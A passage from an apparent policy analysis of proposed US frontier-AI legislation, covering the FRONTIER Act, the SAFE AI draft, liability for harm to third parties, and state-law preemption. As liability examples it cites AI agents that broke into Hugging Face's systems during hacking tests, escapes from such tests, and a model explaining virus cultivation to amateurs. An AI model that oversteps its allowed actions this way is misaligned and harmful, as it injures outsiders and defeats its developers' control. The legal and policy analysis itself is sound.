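| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
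| Release | Government can block dangerous models | Needs approval first | Must meet government standards; government can block it |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Works through licensing | Yes |

Obernolte led the July version of the FRONTIER Act but has not formally joined the revised one. The July version went further than the states in several respects. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that verifiers would have judged whether the largest developers' safety practices were adequate. They could have found Eastmoor's two days inadequate, if Eastmoor were large enough to be covered. The July version's definition of a critical safety incident had four triggers, three of which required no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Only one of the four kinds of incident in SB 53 requires no harm.

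The penalties were also on a different scale. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million per violation *per day*. If a court treated Northgate's missing tests as a single continuing violation, 30 days would cost

30 × $1 million = $30 million

which is what the company saved by releasing early.

The SAFE AI draft is the strictest of the three. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would resemble the cap on self-improvement that a California agency recommended in November. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could issue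 emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

Outside audits may begin before any of these bills requires them. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, a year before Illinois's audit duty begins.

### Liability for what a model does to outsiders

The SAFE AI draft is also the one that would change who pays for harm. Hashim and colleagues describe it as "holding developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third-parties", but they do not specify whether a victim would have to prove fault. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors stress civil penalties and emergency powers and do not mention liability to third parties. Neither account settles the important question of whether the draft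 imposes strict liability.

The description fits strict liability better. Developers usually try to prevent unintended behaviour by their models, so a defence of reasonable care would excuse developers in many of the cases the rule seems meant to cover. But legislators who want strict liability can say so explicitly. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, imposes "strict liability" and gives victims a remedy without proof of negligence or a defect. That bill covers only catastrophic harms, a limit that Hashim and colleagues do not mention for the SAFE AI draft.

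A law could also take a middle course and treat models like employees. Employers normally have to pay when an employee carelessly injures someone at work, even if they hired and supervised the employee well. Similarly, a developer would have to pay whenever its model did something that a person would have been at fault for doing. The developer's own care would be irrelevant, but the victim would still have to show that the model's conduct was wrongful.

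The Hugging Face break-in shows how the choice between strict liability and a duty of care would affect a victim's claim. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face, which was plainly a third party. Under strict liability, Hugging Face could recover its losses once it proved that OpenAI's agents had caused them. Under a duty of care, it would also have to prove that OpenAI had been careless, for instance by leaving the tests unmonitored.

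Hugging Face might lose a negligence suit even if OpenAI had been careless. Its losses were probably mostly the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, and negligence law generally doesn't cover purely financial loss. SB 1047 wouldn't have helped it much, because only the Attorney General could have sued under the bill and its duty of care concerned critical harm. Congress could pass a statute giving companies in this position their own claim, provided it specified which losses they could recover.

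Strict liability also affects how *often* a developer does something risky. Suppose that a hacking test, run with every precaution a court would demand, still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape that costs outsiders $20 million. The expected cost to them is

$20 million / 1,000 = $20,000 per test

If the test is worth $15,000 to a careful developer, the developer will run it under a negligence rule, because it won't have to pay for an escape it took reasonable care to prevent. Under strict liability, it would skip the test or find a safer one. Shavell made this general point about negligence in 1980. For example, courts consider how carefully a driver drove but rarely whether the trip was worth making.

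In a commentary, the Institute for Law & AI also argues against SB 1047's earlier "reasonable assurance" standard. It says that developers will focus on satisfying the attorney general if they are liable only when the attorney general can prove that their safety plan fell short of the standard. Under strict liability, they would focus on preventing harm because they would have to pay for it regardless. The Institute considers the effect on innovation the strongest objection to strict liability, but replies that the rule only makes developers pay for the harm they cause.

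That reply is partly right, but it assumes that developers also receive most of the benefit. The whole industry may learn from a hacking test how models escape, while the company that ran it pays for every accident. Strict liability could then discourage some tests that are worth their risk to society. Legislators could subsidize safety research or protect tests that follow an approved design, though the second option would revive part of the dispute over whether the developer took enough care.

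"Unintended" raises a different problem, because it could refer to the developer's intention or to anyone's. Suppose two amateurs persuade Northgate's model to explain how to grow a virus, then infect their neighbours. The model did what its users intended, but not what Northgate intended. If only the developer's intention counts, the neighbours could sue Northgate. If anyone's intention counts, the rule would cover runaway agents but little deliberate misuse. SB 1047 would have reached further in biology than the rule would on this second reading, though only for very large harms, because its duty of care covered models that "materially enabled" someone else's attack.

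Trahan has proposed a separate liability bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

No liability rule can recover $130 billion from a company worth $5 billion. The SAFE AI draft depends less on liability than a duty of care alone would, because it would also let the government test a model and block it before it causes harm. Liability would then matter most for accidents the size of the Hugging Face break-in, which are too small to justify banning a model but could be signs of something worse.

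### Whether the state duties survive

No federal statute yet overrides the three state laws. President Trump's December 2025 order relies on lawsuits and threats to withhold funding, which by July 2026 had helped to narrow laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas but had not stopped these three, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. The danger to them has come from Congress, where the June House draft would have pre-empted state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate's September draft would also have overridden state AI laws. All three December proposals leave stronger state laws in place. But a bill would also have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*,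 and pre-emption is an obvious concession to offer for his signature. Ordinary negligence law looks safer than the frontier statutes because the June draft exempted state laws of "general applicability", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*.
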